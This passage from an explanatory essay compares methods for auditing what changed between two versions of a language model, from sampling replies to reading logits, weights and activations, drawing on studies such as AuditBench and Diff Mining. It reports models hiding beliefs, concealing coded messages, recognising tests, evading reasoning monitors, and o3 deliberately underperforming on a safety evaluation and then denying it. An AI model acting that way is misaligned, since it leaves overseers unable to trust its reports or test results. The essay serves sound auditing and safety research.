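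Kempf and colleagues conclude that methods limited to an API can find only differences that appear in the outputs, and that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the one that was missed. Google DeepMind instead blames the model organism. It argues that training a model to have one strange behaviour also causes other changes, some more noticeable than the intended one, and suspects that this leaves many model organisms slightly "lobotomized".

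Kempf and colleagues are right about their own prompts, on which the two models barely differed in how often they assumed a female user. A method that reported such a difference would have been wrong for those prompts. But a question about wedding clothes can reveal the change in the outputs. The training examples were personal questions, whereas one of the 57 prompts asked for an article for a travel guide to Morocco. The copy may have learned to assume a female user only for one kind of question, rather than in general.

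Google DeepMind's argument is a good reason not to score a method only on whether it names the planted behaviour, because that counts other true findings as failures. But it excuses the agent too easily, since the agent could have asked what to wear to a wedding. Real updates also make several changes at once, and an auditor would want to know about both the assumption and the shorter replies.

The agent may have missed the assumption because each run reports only one difference, so a change that affects most replies can keep one that affects few from being reported. An auditor could use the agent's instructions to list the differences already found and ask for others. Asking both models for one-paragraph answers would also make the difference in length less distracting.

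An auditor who already suspects that gender matters can easily confirm the assumption. Cywiński and colleagues started the copy's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the copy finish it. A small language model that read the result named the right gender more than 90% of the time, although it was told that the secret was the user's gender and had only two answers to choose from. Two-choice questions would also work. If the copy gave the answer that suits a woman 90% of the time and the original did so 50% of the time, about 17 questions would be enough to detect the difference.

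### Triggers that nobody thinks to try

A behaviour with a rare trigger is harder to find, because prompts about a general subject won't set it off. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 copies of a model, each altered to talk about a particular topic. One copy answers the question "Are LLMs smart?" by comparing language models to basketball stars, but only if the message begins with "Your SEP code is" and a number starting with 432. With any other number, it gives an ordinary answer.

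Goel and colleagues then tried to identify the topic each of 100 copies had been trained on. They asked each copy directly, or asked it 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic from the replies. They also tried their own method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, which uses the weights. A judge scored the guesses on a five-point scale. In further tests, the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

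| Method | Code at the start | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the training | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

When Goel and colleagues put the code in front of the same 20 questions, the replies revealed the topic about as well as the weights did. The outputs were informative enough only with the right prompt. Even an auditor who knew the sentence about the SEP code, but not its three digits, would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing them on each try. An auditor who knew nothing about the code could find the right prompt only by luck, and sending additional ordinary prompts would hardly help.

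A trigger can also be a situation. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one of their *AuditBench* behaviours into models so that they hide coded messages about AI welfare in their output, but only when the task appears to be writing training data for AI. In another behaviour, the model's replies become more excitable as a conversation goes on, which an audit that uses only single messages would miss. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of long conversations that directly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent misclassified it as flattery.

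### Reasoning that never reaches the reply

Two versions can give the same reply for different reasons. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a model organism, based on Qwen 3.6 27B, that has a secret belief about its user's gender. When a user asks whether the model believes they are male or female, its reasoning states that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, and its reply then denies it.

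An older version with no such belief could give the same denial. An auditor comparing the two replies would correctly find no difference between them. The provider's summary of the reasoning, if there is one, might not mention the belief.

The belief does affect other replies. When the user asks for a translation of a sentence about being pleased with a trip, the model uses its belief about their gender, presumably to choose between masculine and feminine forms. So an auditor with the right prompts could still detect the change. A change in reasoning that affected no reply to any prompt would make no difference to users, but an auditor can never try every prompt. A change that affects none of the tested replies could still affect what the model does in a new situation.

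### Models that recognise a test

Auditors also assume that a model responds to their prompts as it would to anyone else's. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied doing so. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

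A change in how often a model recognises tests can look like a change in how well it behaves. Suppose two versions never misbehave when they recognise a test, and misbehave in 10% of all other conversations. If the older version recognises 20% of the auditor's prompts as tests and the newer one 60%, the auditor measures misbehaviour rates of 8% and 4%. The measured rate halves, even though both versions misbehave equally often with users who aren't testing them.

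To check whether the newer version recognises staged scenarios, an auditor can compare it with the older version on both those scenarios and ordinary prompts from real users. If the newer version behaves better only in the staged scenarios, it may be recognising them. This check is much weaker for behaviour that ordinary prompts rarely bring out, and auditors often stage scenarios to study such behaviour.

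Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is especially hard to detect, because a model that deliberately fails a problem can give the same wrong answer as one that can't solve it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which auditors examined two sandbagging models and three normal ones, and classified only one of the five correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the same contest as a case where access to outputs was not enough.

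### What token probabilities add

With both versions' scores for every possible next token, an auditor can exaggerate the differences between them. In its basic form, the method replaces the newer version's logits with

ℓ = ℓ_new + α(ℓ_new − ℓ_old)

where α sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose a telling word has a probability of 0.1% in the older version and 1% in the newer one. An auditor who only sampled replies would need about 1,050 from each version to detect that difference. With α at 1, the word's probability rises to about 9%, and with α at 2, to about 51%, so a few samples would probably include it. The exaggerated replies show the direction of the change, not how often users would meet it.

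*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a method of this kind on the *AuditBench* models. The method substantially improved on earlier ones for models trained on documents describing the planted behaviour. It also worked without the original model, by comparing the altered model with a reference with a safety prompt.

If the telling word is very improbable in both versions, the auditor may need such a large α that the text becomes incoherent. Kocher and colleagues avoid this problem by not generating text at all. Their method, Diff Mining, works as follows:

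1. Feed both models the same 1,000 ordinary web texts and record their logits at the first 30 positions of each.
2. At every position, note the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the most frequent ones.

One test of the method used a model with 52 planted false beliefs about what AI training rewards. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. One was that recipes score better if they include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Spanish and multilingual texts also brought up colour names, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish.

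An auditor could not work out the rule about recipes from the word "chocolate" alone, but can use a list of tokens to decide what to test. In this case, the auditor can request recipes from both versions and count how many include chocolate.

Diff Mining needs logits for the whole vocabulary, and both models must split text into tokens the same way. If an API returns only the top 20 candidates, "chocolate" would rarely be among them when the text is about something else. This may be partly why Kempf and colleagues, who used the top 20, found mostly formatting differences between the Gemini releases.

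### What weights and activations add

Diff Interpretation Tuning trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, that makes an altered model describe how it was altered. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of their altered copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" with each copy's known topic. When they attached it to the other 100 copies and asked the same question, the copies usually named their topics without receiving the trigger.

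The method remains a proof of concept because it answers only one question about small, artificial changes, while a real release can change thousands of things at once. Its scores fell when Goel and colleagues changed all the weights of one Qwen model instead of using LoRA, although they stayed high for a Gemma model. Every copy had a hidden topic, so an auditor would also have to check whether the adapter reports one for a model that has none.

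*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* simplifies the difference between the two sets of weights by keeping only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. This can preserve the planted behaviour while removing the later training to hide it. The conference paper reports large gains on models that learned their behaviour from documents, but almost none on models that learned it from example conversations.

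An auditor who has the weights can also train the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters to make it show a suspected behaviour. Models that already have the behaviour then show it more strongly than those that don't, and this difference separated seven *AuditBench* models from the original Qwen3 14B. Training too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because any model will then learn the behaviour. The auditor also has to know in advance which behaviour to test for.

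Access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can help even when its replies reveal nothing. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. When applied to the models with the secret about gender, it named the right gender 97% of the time, even while they denied knowing it. Like the auditor in the earlier test, it had to choose between male and female, so the result doesn't show that it would have discovered the assumption unprompted.

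In a second test, which was closer to an open search, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, then asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They gave the oracle only the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on that request. An auditing agent could usually identify the subject of the training from the oracle's descriptions, although five of the six fine-tuned models showed almost no misbehaviour on unrelated questions.

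Activation oracles have limits too. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle recovered a secret word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier method that read model internals recovered it just 4% of the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports 93% recovery for models that gave hints about their word, but found that models were harder to read when they kept the word secret more strictly.

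### Are outputs enough for a rigorous audit?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that access to weights and activations lets auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the company's internal test results. An auditor who glanced at the 500 training examples for the Gemma model would have known what to test.

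*AuditBench* provides the best counterevidence. Its three most successful tools, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, all used the model-written batches described earlier. The audited model continued each text as plain text, as a user's message or as its own reply. On the easiest models to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

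Some models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. An agent that could only chat found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. Access to a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 runs, and letting the model continue replies that another model had begun raised it to 15.

This result is less encouraging for outside auditors than it looks. Many services don't let a customer write the beginning of a model's reply or continue a user's message. The agent often failed to use good evidence, so a better agent might gain more from access to activations. No tool helped much with the hardest models, where the average success rate was 22.2%.

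The test models may also make methods that use weights or activations look better than they are, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. A behaviour that emerges from a company's full training process could be more diffuse.

Simple output-only methods are good enough to detect a change that shows in ordinary replies, such as the Gemma copy's shorter answers, and access to the weights adds little. More access helps mainly when the auditor doesn't know how to trigger the changed behaviour. In that case, a list of suspicious tokens or a guess based on the weights can suggest what to ask, and sampled replies can then confirm the behaviour.

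AI companies have begun to give a few outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its other evaluators get less access. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor's agreement sets the scope of its work and what it may see. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

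An outside auditor who finds a suspicious difference but can't explain it could send the prompts to one of these assessors. If the agreement covers it, the assessor might be able to read the reasoning behind the replies or check whether the model recognised a test.
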